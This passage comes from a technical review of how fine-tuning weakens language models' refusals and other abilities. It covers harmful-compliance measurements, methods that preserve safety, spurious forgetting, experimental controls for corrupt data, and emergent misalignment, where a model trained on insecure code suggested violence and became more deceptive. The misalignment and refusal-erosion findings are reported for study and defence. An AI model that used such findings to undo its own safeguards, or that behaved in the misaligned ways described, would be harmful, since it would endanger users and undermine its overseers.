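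Finally, they copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal. A figure this high is expected unless fine-tuning changed the small output step that follows, because the model computes its next word directly from this state. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying those states had less effect, and the effect grew with depth, which suggests that much of the relevant change happens in the later layers.

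Refusals also came back quickly. Ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. Without any retraining, making the model begin its response with an apology cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama variant and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Ten examples probably could not rebuild everything a model needs to recognise harmful requests across many subjects. But a model that refused every request would also score 0%. Guo and colleagues checked the repaired models on MMLU and two other question-answering tests, which contain few requests a model might refuse, so the results do not show that the models could again refuse only what they should.

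The three explanations are more compatible than their proponents suggest. Gradient conflict concerns which updates weaken refusals, curvature concerns how harmless updates can turn into harmful ones, and routing concerns what has changed in the model after fine-tuning. Conflicting gradients could disrupt routing whether or not curvature contributes. The evidence is strongest for the claim that examples differ in how much they weaken refusals, and weakest for the curvature explanation.

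### Refusals as something the model forgets

If a loss of refusals is a kind of forgetting, methods that protect other abilities should protect refusals too. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unforgotten Safety* with methods from continual learning. They first trained a Llama 2 7B model for safety on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then trained it with LoRA on school mathematics, Python code, or film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative.

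| Method | Harmful compliance after mathematics | After sentiment labels | After code | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

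Elastic weight consolidation estimates how important each weight is for refusals and penalises changes to the important ones. With θᵢ for a weight, θᵢ* for its value in the safe model and Fᵢ for its importance, the added loss is

(λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Learning without forgetting needs no safety data and keeps the fine-tuned model's final internal state on the new training prompts close to the safe model's. Dark experience replay stores some safety examples with the safe model's scores for each token, and penalises the fine-tuned model for departing from those scores. For the mathematics run, Alssum and colleagues stored 250 safety examples, or 5% of the size of the new dataset.

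Gradient projection (the method's name is A-GEM) acts directly on conflict. At each update, it compares the new gradient g with the gradient r on stored safety examples. If their product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

g ← g − (g · r / ‖r‖²) · r

With the gradients from the earlier example, g = (3, 1) and r = (−1, 2), the corrected gradient is (2.8, 1.4). Its product with r is zero, so to a first approximation the update no longer harms the refusals. The correction reduced compliance after mathematics training from 66.0% to 0.9% and lowered the mathematics score by 2.2 points. This result is better evidence for gradient conflict than any of the rankings, because the correction changes the conflict itself without changing the training data. The result is also compatible with the curvature account, because Springer and colleagues accept that a correction could work if it kept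 up with the changing gradient, and this one is recomputed at every update. Elastic weight consolidation, which relies on a fixed estimate of which weights matter, protected refusals much less well during mathematics training, though a poorly chosen λ could also explain that.

The sentiment column is the closest of these results to trivial data. Its answers have at most 1 bit of entropy, and the model saw as many examples as in the mathematics run, but it complied with only 6.2% of the harmful requests. This could mean that short labels barely affect how a model responds to open-ended requests, or that the model answered some harmful requests with "positive" or another useless reply, which a judge would count as safe. The published tables do not give the rate before fine-tuning, so 6.2% may not be an increase. An experiment with the "42" file should count refusals, compliance and irrelevant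 replies separately, because a model that replies "42" to a request for help with fraud has not refused.

Comparing different sources of answers also supports the forgetting view. Fraser and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, using either the original answers or the model's own. Training on its own answers reduced its safety far less. With Dolly, the model even became slightly safer after one epoch, then fell slightly below its starting point. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, too, human answers raised harmful responses far more than the model's own answers did. Refusals are like other abilities in this respect, and the mechanical process of fine-tuning cannot be the only cause of their loss.

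The loss of refusals also differs from forgetting in how damage affects test scores. Damage to an ability such as arithmetic lowers the score, but enough general damage can make a model look safer, because complying with a harmful request takes some competence. Qwen3 0.6B may be an example. Qi and colleagues found that training for more epochs did not always raise harmful compliance, and suggested that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful questions too.

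Instruction data may also teach a model to answer everything, since nearly every request in Alpaca and Dolly receives an answer. Replaying refusals would help whether the model had learned this new behaviour or forgotten the old one, so the success of replay doesn't prove that forgetting was the cause.

A larger internal change also doesn't always weaken refusals more. Hawkins and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifted the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In five of their six models, training in English caused the largest shift, yet it often changed compliance the least. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts went with the largest increases in compliance.

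Methods that protect refusals can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues measured this only in runs whose training data contained some harmful examples. In those runs, models trained with dark experience replay refused between 9% and 16% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained with learning without forgetting refused 3% or less. Any test of refusals needs harmless requests that sound harmful as well as harmful ones.

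### How much safety scores vary

A harmful-compliance rate from a single run is unreliable. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of two open models five times on each of two datasets, changing only the random seed. The largest gap appeared in the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, where compliance with SORRY-Bench requests ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. Some of this gap comes from training and some from the random sampling of responses. When the researchers tested the same trained model five times, its score still varied, and scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned model, asked twice to insult a group of foreign students, rebuked the user the first time and wrote the insults the second.

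Setting the sampling temperature to zero removes the variation between repeated tests, but not the variation between training runs. It may also make a model look safer than it is in normal use. The fine-tuned Llama models complied more often on average at a temperature of 0.7, which is closer to how people use them, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. The paper describes both original models as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions, so it is unclear which versions were fine-tuned. The base versions may have rarely refused requests even before fine-tuning.

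He and colleagues found even larger differences between runs. Training on 100 random examples of school mathematics led to an average compliance of 41.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 22 points either way. Training on the examples they had ranked as most harmful gave 53.4%, well within that margin. Their largest effects, including the one from rewriting answers as lists, are too big to be explained by this variation, but many of the smaller differences in this literature might not be.

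The choice of test can matter more than the seed. Guo and colleagues' Llama variant with 10,000 extra safety examples complied with 59.6% of HEx-PHI requests after fine-tuning, while the released chat model complied with 6.2% before fine-tuning. On StrongREJECT, the same variant resisted 90.5% of requests before fine-tuning and 47.0% after, close to the released model's original 44.8%. Fine-tuning appears to have left the variant much less safe than Meta's release when measured by HEx-PHI, but only to have undone the extra safety training when measured by StrongREJECT.

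Comparing results across papers is even riskier. After fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, a Llama 3 8B model complied with 25.9% of harmful requests in He and colleagues' study, while Llama 3.1 8B complied with 75.4% in Guo and colleagues'. The models differ slightly, but the studies also used different harmful requests and different standards for compliance. He and colleagues counted only responses with the highest harmfulness rating. Even a response that counts as compliance may be harmless. When Fraser and colleagues asked for political insults, one model produced a vague remark about the economy, and the automatic judge marked the request as fulfilled.

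In Fraser and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini became safer after training on the same two datasets that had made the open models less safe. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during fine-tuning or when the model responds. Such safeguards would make a commercial fine-tuning service unsuitable for measuring what a dataset does on its own.

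## Testing whether an ability is gone or only unused

A low score after fine-tuning does not show whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped using it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 fictitious people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 updates its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

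To test what knowledge remained, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so this retraining couldn't supply the missing answers. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% in copies taken during those 150 updates, and to 96% in the final model. They call such a drop "spurious forgetting". In their account, the model keeps its knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task.

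Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which a few updates on a relevant task can undo. In 2024, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan attributed some forgetting to a change in how the model infers the task from a prompt, and showed that a different prompt could restore lost abilities.

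The table lists five tests for a surviving ability, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | If the score returns | If it does not return |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | The ability was there, but the usual prompt no longer triggered it | Very little, because a new habit can override an instruction |
| Start the answer in the model's old style | The model can still reason in that style, provided the opening did not give away the solution | The model may have slipped back into its new style |
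| Sample many answers | Correct answers became rarer but not impossible | The ability is gone, or too rare for that number of samples |
| Train briefly on unrelated text the original model wrote | The ability survived, provided the text could not have taught it | The damage is deeper, or the text was too short or of the wrong kind |
| Inspect or repair the weights | The damage can be separated from what the model learned | The repair may have removed the wrong part of the change |

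The original model should take every test too, because a better prompt can help any model. A useful measure is the share of the gap that closes:

R = 1 − (gap after the remedy) / (gap before it)

If a new prompt raises the damaged model's score from 55 to 66 and the original model's from 70 to 72, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 6, so R is 60%.

### Training on another model's answers

A 2026 study on the online forum LessWrong, the source of the number-list result above, applied nearly all of these tests. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune a student model on a teacher model's answers to the everyday questions in Alpaca, and repeated this with many student-teacher pairs. Students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Some did much worse on olympiad problems and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Scores fell most on the harder MATH-500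 problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from Alpaca made no difference.

The damage seems to have affected reasoning more than knowledge, since an MMLU answer is a single token while olympiad problems need long reasoning. Each test used only 200 questions. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to prove that a recovery is complete.

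The first of the researchers' four hypotheses is that the student gets worse by imitating a less capable teacher. But Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. A line fitted to all the student-teacher pairs predicted substantial damage even when the two were equally capable, though the fit depended heavily on the Llama models. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also found that the teacher's ability was not the key factor. Qwen3.5-4B kept more of its score on GPQA, a science test, after training on its own rewrites of a set of responses than after training on GPT-4.1's rewrites. But it also learned the intended trait less strongly from its own rewrites, which may partly explain why it forgot less.

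The second hypothesis is that text with high perplexity for the student changes its weights erratically. This does not fit the weak correlation between perplexity and damage. It also does not fit the experiment in which students were trained on Llama 3.1 8B's continuations of three-digit number sequences. These number lists had higher perplexity than chat answers but did less harm.

The number lists are the closest thing in the study to a trivial dataset, and they suggest that training on bare numbers need not stop a model from reasoning elsewhere. This may not hold for the "42" file, because the list prompts included an instruction to skip any explanation, and training on them did not push the model to change its answers to prompts without that instruction. The "42" file's question, "What is 17 + 25?", doesn't ask for brevity, so a model trained on it might learn to be brief everywhere.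 Adding "Give only the number" to every training prompt in that file would test this.

The third hypothesis is that fine-tuning acts like random noise in the weights, which should damage the model in every context. To test this, the researchers trained the student on an equal mix of its own answers, labelled mode A, and the teacher's answers, labelled mode B. The student then reasoned badly when the system prompt specified mode B and normally when it specified mode A. This shows that the harmful habit and the intact ability can exist in the same weights. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary runs, because half of the training data here preserved the old behaviour in mode A.

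The researchers favour the fourth hypothesis, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it is bad at using. Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with LaTeX and headings, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama's answers. Students trained on their own answers, written under an instruction to talk like a pirate, lost little performance except on IFEval, which directly penalises such quirks. The harm would therefore have to come from a change in the steps and checks that make up the reasoning, not just in the wording.

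Preventing the student from absorbing the style should then prevent the damage. The researchers tried this by including examples of the teacher's answers in the training prompts and leaving them out at test time, so that the student could treat the style as a response to those examples. This helped Qwen 235B and DeepSeek V3.1 but helped Llama 70B and Qwen 4B less. A similar prompt without the teacher's answers never helped.

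### Prompts, openings and repeated samples

One way to test this is to change the prompt, for example by asking for full working, including a worked example, putting the question in another language or switching on a separate reasoning mode. In the LessWrong study, two Qwen3 models that were trained on another model's answers with reasoning mode off showed less damage when tested with it on. Their training had not included any reasoning tokens.

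Failing to recover an ability this way proves little, as Sheikh found with the model trained about eight times on the same worked solutions. After a harsh round of instruction tuning, neither this model nor the one trained on each solution once started its reasoning section unprompted. Each solved about a third of the problems or fewer, and their scores were only 9.7 points apart. When Sheikh opened the reasoning section for them, the gap was 35.4 points, so their failure to start reasoning had hidden most of the difference between them.

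The drilled model often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself, so Sheikh added "Wait" whenever it stopped early or gave no final answer, up to eight times per problem. This recovered 41% of the model's extra loss after instruction tuning, but only 6.5% after training on bare answers. Sheikh's preregistered rule classified the weaker recovery as lost competence, but a later experiment with brief retraining reversed that conclusion.

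A stronger prompt is to give the fine-tuned model the beginning of an answer that the original model wrote. Because this opening may already contain the difficult step, the LessWrong researchers gave the same Qwen-written openings to Qwen models trained on Llama's answers and to Llama models. The Qwen models improved much faster, so the openings must have done more than give away part of the solution.

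It is unclear how long the opening should be. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that task alignment usually extends only a few tokens into an answer. If so, a short opening should be enough. Sheikh's drilled model is a counterexample, because opening its reasoning section did not restore its accuracy. Trying openings of 10, 50 and 200 tokens would show how much help a model needs, as long as the experimenter discards any that already state the result.

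Repeated sampling tests whether correct answers have become rare. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. But 64 random guesses on a four-option question also almost always include the right letter, so checking whether any attempt succeeds is only useful for questions with open answers. Even for those, a weaker model should be run on the same test to show how much repeated attempts can raise a low score.

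The LessWrong researchers sampled up to 64 answers per olympiad problem from Qwen 30B, before and after training it on Llama's answers. The gap between the two versions narrowed as the number of samples grew but did not fully close. Some of the loss was therefore in reliability, meaning the trained model could still solve some problems but did so less often. The remaining gap could be real damage, or solutions that had become too rare to appear in 64 attempts.

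### Brief retraining

The best evidence for the style hypothesis comes from retraining the damaged students on a few chat answers they wrote before the damage. Their performance on mathematics usually returned quickly, even though the answers were unrelated to the test problems. A few ordinary conversations are very unlikely to teach olympiad mathematics, so the students had probably kept the ability. This argument depends on using little text, because a large collection of the original model's answers could pass on its abilities as well as its style.

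Sheikh's results were similar. A single update on correct solutions to new problems raised the drilled model from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, on 160 examples in total, closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained model. Because those examples contained mathematics, Sheikh also tried training on the base model's reasoned responses to chat prompts with almost no mathematics. Twenty updates closed 98% of the gap after instruction tuning and 97% after training on bare answers. The drilled model still had its mathematical ability, although prompting had failed to recover most of it. Sheikh points out that the reasoning is still gone in practice for anyone who fine-tunes such a model and does no further training.

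Whether retraining brings an ability back can depend on the form of the retraining text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examined models trained to forget particular content. The content came back after retraining on sentences of the same form about other people or things, but not after retraining on text about the same people or things in a different format. If one kind of text fails to restore an ability, that is therefore weak evidence that the ability is gone. After the "42" run, it would make sense to try both general conversation and worked solutions to easy problems from another subject.

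Reinforcement learning is a less useful test. In the LessWrong study, rewarding damaged students for solving olympiad problems often restored performance, but not consistently. The researchers suspect that better settings would have helped, so the failures don't show that the ability was gone. Nor do the successes show that it was still there, because the training could have improved the students' mathematics directly.

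LoRA leaves the original weights in place, which might make recovery unusually easy, so the LessWrong researchers repeated the experiment with full-weight training on students below 100 billion parameters. The Qwen models recovered completely after retraining on their own answers, but Llama 70B did not. Its damage had also appeared in both modes of the labelled-data test. Llama 70B is the study's clearest candidate for lasting damage, though more retraining text might have repaired it.

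### Inspecting and repairing the weights

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, looked for the part of a weight change that hides old knowledge. They pretrained a small model on two sets of invented biographies, with each set's answers drawn from a separate list of words, then fine-tuned it on facts about new people, with all answers drawn from the second list. Recall of the old facts with answers from the first list collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined. Fine-tuning never included these facts, so they must have survived the collapse.

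The explanation starts from the scores the model gives to possible answers. For each old fact a, Palit and colleagues split the change in those scores since the start of fine-tuning into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here c is the average change over all old facts of the same type, and v is the rest of the change for an individual fact. Suppose the model scores the correct city at 8 and a city from the second list at 5. If training raises every city on the second list by 4 for all old questions, the wrong city now scores highest, at 9, but the model's ranking of the cities on the first list has not changed. Subtracting c from the scores removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion, which came from v and was a real loss.

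The same shared shift appeared in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model. After the model was fine-tuned on new facts, removing the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix largely restored its recall of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Without this edit, recall of the old facts recovered only when the new answers were arbitrary, such as a random employer for an invented person. When the new facts had a pattern, as with products and their manufacturers, the shared shift kept helping the model predict them, and training never reversed it.

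By this reasoning, the shift from training on a file where every answer is "43" might never reverse either. The training only has to push the model in one direction, towards "43", and the model has no individual facts to learn afterwards. Other abilities could stay hidden until the end of the run and return once that direction is removed. No experiment here has tested this prediction.

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, nearly reverse the procedure by keeping the strong directions and discarding the weak ones. Their method needs no data and no training, only the model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

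1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, one matrix at a time.
2. Use singular value decomposition to split each difference into separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value.
3. Set a threshold from the median strength. For a square matrix it is about 2.86 times the median.
4. Add only the directions above the threshold back to the original weights.

If the strengths are 10, 4, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the median is 1, and only the first two directions remain. This assumes that the new task occupies a few strong directions and that the weak ones are noise left over from thousands of small batches.

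Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B separately on seven tasks and tested each resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. The table compares their repair with a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights.

| Outcome | Spectral repair | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy recovered | 80.9% | 76.3% |
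| Gains on other benchmarks kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Score on the new task kept | 97.3% | 97.5% |

The spectral method's main advantage is that it keeps more of the incidental gains. In the worst case, training on medical questions lowered Qwen's GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 87.6% of that drop, bringing the score to about 82%, while the weighted average recovered 92.3%. The repair also restored some lost refusals. It can fail if the useful part of the change is spread over many weak directions.

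These recoveries don't prove that the fine-tuned model still had the abilities, because the method starts from the original weights. Restoring all of those weights would bring back every old ability, even one that fine-tuning had destroyed. The recoveries do show that most of the damage wasn't necessary for learning the new task. Palit and colleagues' edit also uses the original weights, but it leaves most of the fine-tuning in place and has a random edit as a control, so it is better evidence that the abilities survived. *HyperRepair* (2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a separate repair pathway, so a restored ability could come partly from that pathway.

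The two repairs assume the damage is in different places. Shuttleworth and colleagues' LoRA results support Palit and colleagues' view, since shrinking a few strong new directions restored lost abilities. The difference may come from the data, as Palit and colleagues' new facts pushed the model in one shared direction, whereas Abro and Tahir's varied tasks could leave more noise between batches. The "42" and "43" files have identical batches and a single answer, so removing the strongest direction seems the better repair to try first, though it may also remove the trained answer.

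### Has the model recovered the ability or learned it again?

If a model recovers an ability after retraining, the retraining may have taught it that ability again. One way to check is to give an undamaged model the same retraining, as Sheikh did. The once-trained model's score barely changed, but it already solved about 95% of the problems and had little room to improve. The recovery after retraining on data with almost no mathematics is stronger evidence that the ability was only unused.

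With facts, the experimenter can keep the answers out of the retraining text. Zheng and colleagues did so by splitting the questions in half. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses paragraphs about the same topic that leave out direct answers to the test questions. This doesn't work as well for a skill, because a method learned on one problem helps with the next. For skills, the remedy is to compare relearning speed with that of a model that never had the ability. If the damaged model needs T₁ updates to reach a chosen score and the inexperienced one needs T₀, the saving is

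S = 1 − T₁/T₀

If a model relearns an ability in 10 updates and learning it from scratch takes 200, the saving is 95%, and most of the ability was probably still there. A saving near zero suggests that little of use remained.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* compares relearning with learning from scratch in small networks trained on an artificial language with four levels of grammar rules. The researchers fine-tuned a network on text that used only half of the rules, then trained it on the full language again. They counted the updates it needed before it used the missing rules at nearly the normal rate, and did the same for a network starting from random weights.

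After a moderate amount of fine-tuning, the network had stopped using the missing rules but relearned those at the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them. After very long fine-tuning, it relearned only the highest-level rules faster than the new network, and was slower at the other three levels. By then, a simple classifier could no longer read the missing rules from the network's internal activations, although it could earlier.

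An ability can survive fine-tuning even if relearning it is slow. At the lowest level, the fine-tuned network was slower than the new one from the start, because it first had to unlearn avoiding those rules. Relearning times also began to rise while the classifier could still read the rules almost perfectly. A large saving in relearning time is therefore good evidence that the ability survived, but if the saving is small, the internal activations need to be checked. This relearning comparison used a single random seed.

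The network stopped using the rules after a time inversely proportional to the learning rate, but lost them internally after a time inversely proportional to the square of the rate. A rate ten times lower therefore delays the first kind of forgetting by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of a hundred, so a short run at a low rate is more likely to hide an ability than to erase it. The internal loss came from random differences between batches. The "42" file has no such differences, so it should cause little internal loss unless Adam keeps pushing the weights steadily in one direction.

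Another check is whether retraining reverses the weight change that removed the knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compares that change with the weight change during retraining. If the two lie largely along the same line, retraining has mostly reversed the damage; otherwise, the model has reached its new score through different weight changes.

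It is hard to find a large language model for comparison that lacks only the ability being tested. Nobody has a copy of Qwen that lacks only mathematics, and a network with random weights would have to learn English as well. An experimenter could instead invent a skill, such as arithmetic in a made-up notation, and teach it to one copy of the model but not to another. Both copies would then go through the "42" run, followed by identical training in the notation. If the first copy learns much faster, the skill survived the run. A recently taught skill may be more fragile than mathematics learned in pretraining, so its loss would not prove that the model had also lost its mathematics.

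## Separating the effect of corrupt data from ordinary forgetting

An investigator can't tell from a damaged model and the "43" file whether the corruption was deliberate. A bug that adds 1 to every sum writes the same file as a saboteur would. Training on that file with the same starting weights, settings and random seed produces the same model, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the script's edit history or messages between the people who worked on it. Errors that occur only in questions with one odd phrase would be a reason to look for such evidence, though bugs can be selective too.

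Control runs can answer a narrower question, which is whether the corrupt content did more damage than matched clean content would have done.

### Four models and three differences

The scores in this example are invented. Four copies of one model are scored on the same reasoning test. Three of them have first been fine-tuned for 600 updates, each on a different file.

| Model | Score | Drop from the row above |
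|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 80 | – |
| Trained on its own answers to varied questions | 79 | 1 (training) |
| Trained on trivial correct answers ("42") | 73 | 6 (triviality) |
| Trained on equally simple wrong answers ("43") | 61 | 12 (wrongness) |

Training itself accounts for 1 point of the 19-point drop, the triviality of the data for 6, and the wrong answers for 12. An experimenter who compared only the first and last rows would attribute the whole drop to the wrong answers.

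A difference in score between two runs is easier to interpret when their files differ in fewer ways. The last two files differ in a single digit, so the 12-point difference is fairly easy to interpret. The effect of "triviality" is less clear, because the "42" file is narrower than the file above it and also has shorter, barer answers. A fifth run could repeat the model's own full sentence, "17 + 25 equals 42." If that model scored 78, repeating one exercise would account for 1 of the 6 points and the bare number for the other 5.

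The effect of wrong answers may also depend on how trivial the data is. Suppose that a model fine-tuned on many different sums scores 77 when the answers are right and 70 when they are wrong. Wrong answers then lower the score by 7 points with varied data and 12 with trivial data, so neither figure measures the effect of wrong answers in general.

Each kind of training needs several runs. If scores from separate runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs of each kind give a 95% margin of about 2.9 points on the difference between two averages. The losses of 6 and 12 points are well outside that margin, but the 1-point loss from training is not distinguishable from zero.

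### What the runs should have in common

| Property | How to match it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Use the same questions in the same order |
| Length and format | Give both sets of answers the same number of tokens, layout and end marker |
| Answer entropy | Compare a constant answer with a constant answer, or a set of sums with the same sums plus 1 |
| Updates and learning rate | Keep the batch size, schedule and optimiser the same, and repeat the comparison at each rate in the sweep |
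| Starting loss | Add a run on correct answers that are about as surprising as the wrong ones |
| KL divergence | Record it at every checkpoint and compare the runs both with and without matching it |

The format of training data affects the result even when the content stays the same. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful training data in other formats, such as by turning bad medical advice into Python functions that encoded the same advice. This reduced the resulting misalignment by 52.5% on average. A comparison between corrupt advice and clean code could therefore show a large difference that had little to do with corruption.

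Starting loss is the hardest property to match, because changing the learning rate doesn't remove the difference in starting loss between the correct answer "42" and the wrong answer "43". One solution is to write the correct sum in a form the model would rarely use, such as the Roman numeral XLII. The experimenter would measure the loss on several such forms and choose the one whose loss is closest to that of "43".

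The "XLII" run tests only whether false answers did any harm beyond that caused by surprise, so the "42" run is still needed. Wrong sums are surprising to a model that can add because they are wrong, so a comparison with "XLII" deliberately excludes part of what makes wrong answers harmful.

### Why matching KL divergence can hide the effect

The experimenter chooses the prompts and learning rate before training, but KL divergence is a result of training. If wrong answers do damage by moving the model further from its original behaviour, comparing models with equal KL divergence from the original removes that damage from the comparison. Similarly, comparing smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs are equally damaged would make smoking look safer.

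Suppose the "43" run ends with a KL divergence of 4 nats and a score of 61, and the "42" run ends with 1 nat and a score of 73. At an early checkpoint, the "43" run also had a KL divergence of 1 nat and scored 71. The gap at equal KL is 2 points, but training on the wrong answer still lowered the final score by 12 points. The 2-point gap only suggests that most of the extra drop in score came with the larger KL divergence.

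In emergent misalignment, a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn the harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned if the training loss includes a KL term. Without that term, training tends towards the broadly misaligned solution, which reaches a lower loss and is more stable. Adding a KL penalty to both the corrupt and the clean run could therefore remove the behaviour under study. The main comparison should use equal numbers of updates, with the comparison at equal KL reported beside it.

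### Consistent errors or shuffled answers

If a file has only one question, the experimenter can corrupt it consistently only by giving that question a single wrong answer. With many sums, the experimenter could add 1 to every answer or shuffle the correct answers so that most questions get a wrong one. Both changes preserve the entropy of the answers. For the 81 sums of two digits from 1 to 9, it is 3.88 bits whether the answers are correct, increased by 1, or shuffled.

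The files differ in how well the question predicts the answer. In the correct and plus-1 files, the question determines the answer completely, so the loss can fall to nearly zero. If the script reshuffles the answers for every repetition, the file acts like the random-number file, and the average loss can't fall below about 2.7 nats. If the script shuffles them once, the model has to memorise 81 unrelated facts. Any extra damage from a shuffled file could therefore come from this unpredictability rather than from the wrong answers themselves. A consistent wrong rule avoids this problem, so it isolates the effect of wrong answers better.

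Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how readily models learn the two kinds of error. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and measured

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false)]

where the sum covers every wrong solution the script could have written. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data scores 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it favoured the truth somewhat. With one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. It had learned the false rule about as readily as the true one.

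This result has limits. The three smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution even when the errors were random, and another consistent rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in each problem, left the correct solution with 55.6%. The models also learned both solutions from scratch, whereas a chat model can already add. Once learned, a plus-1 rule is as predictable as correct addition, but a chat model initially assigns its answers lower probability.

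Random errors can also do less harm than systematic ones. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that small models trained on addition still performed well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the training answers. Models trained on their own answers, whose errors followed a pattern, did worse than models trained on similarly accurate data with random errors. Training on a shuffled file might therefore understate the harm from a real bug, which usually makes the same mistake every time.

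*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software for such experiments on the same 81 sums. The software can train a model on correct answers, on a fixed wrong answer to each sum, or on answers that follow a rule, such as the correct answer plus 18. The control for that rule instead adds a random number from 1 to 18, chosen once per question and then kept fixed. All runs use the same training recipe. The rule and control runs leave 24 sums out of training to test whether the model learned the rule or memorised the answers. The manual reports no results.

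In the toolkit, the model trained on fixed wrong answers starts from the model already trained on correct sums, so it has been through two rounds of training. Comparing the two models would mix the effect of wrong answers with the effect of a second round. The proper control would be an extra run in which a copy trains on the correct sums twice.

One drawback of a consistent wrong rule is that the model may apply it elsewhere. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), training on wrong mathematics answers lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 22.6 points across eight models. Scores on the science questions of ARC-Challenge fell by only 0.3 points, and instruction following rose by 0.7. The models may have learned to make mistakes in mathematics, and the other two scores show no sign of a general loss. After a plus-1 run, the experimenter should check how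 many newly wrong answers are off by exactly 1 and report mathematics results separately from all others.

### Emergent misalignment and its controls

In the best-known experiment on corrupt content, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws that the answers did not disclose. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Two control models did not become misaligned in this way. One was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The second control suggests that flawed code alone was not enough and that the apparent purpose of the conversation mattered. A model can learn from that purpose because it appears in the training text, unlike the private intent of whoever assembled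 the file.

The size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the GPT-4o experiment with a wider set of tests, including 240 unfinished sentences for the model to complete. Higher scores are better in every row.

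| Test | Untouched | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Unfinished sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

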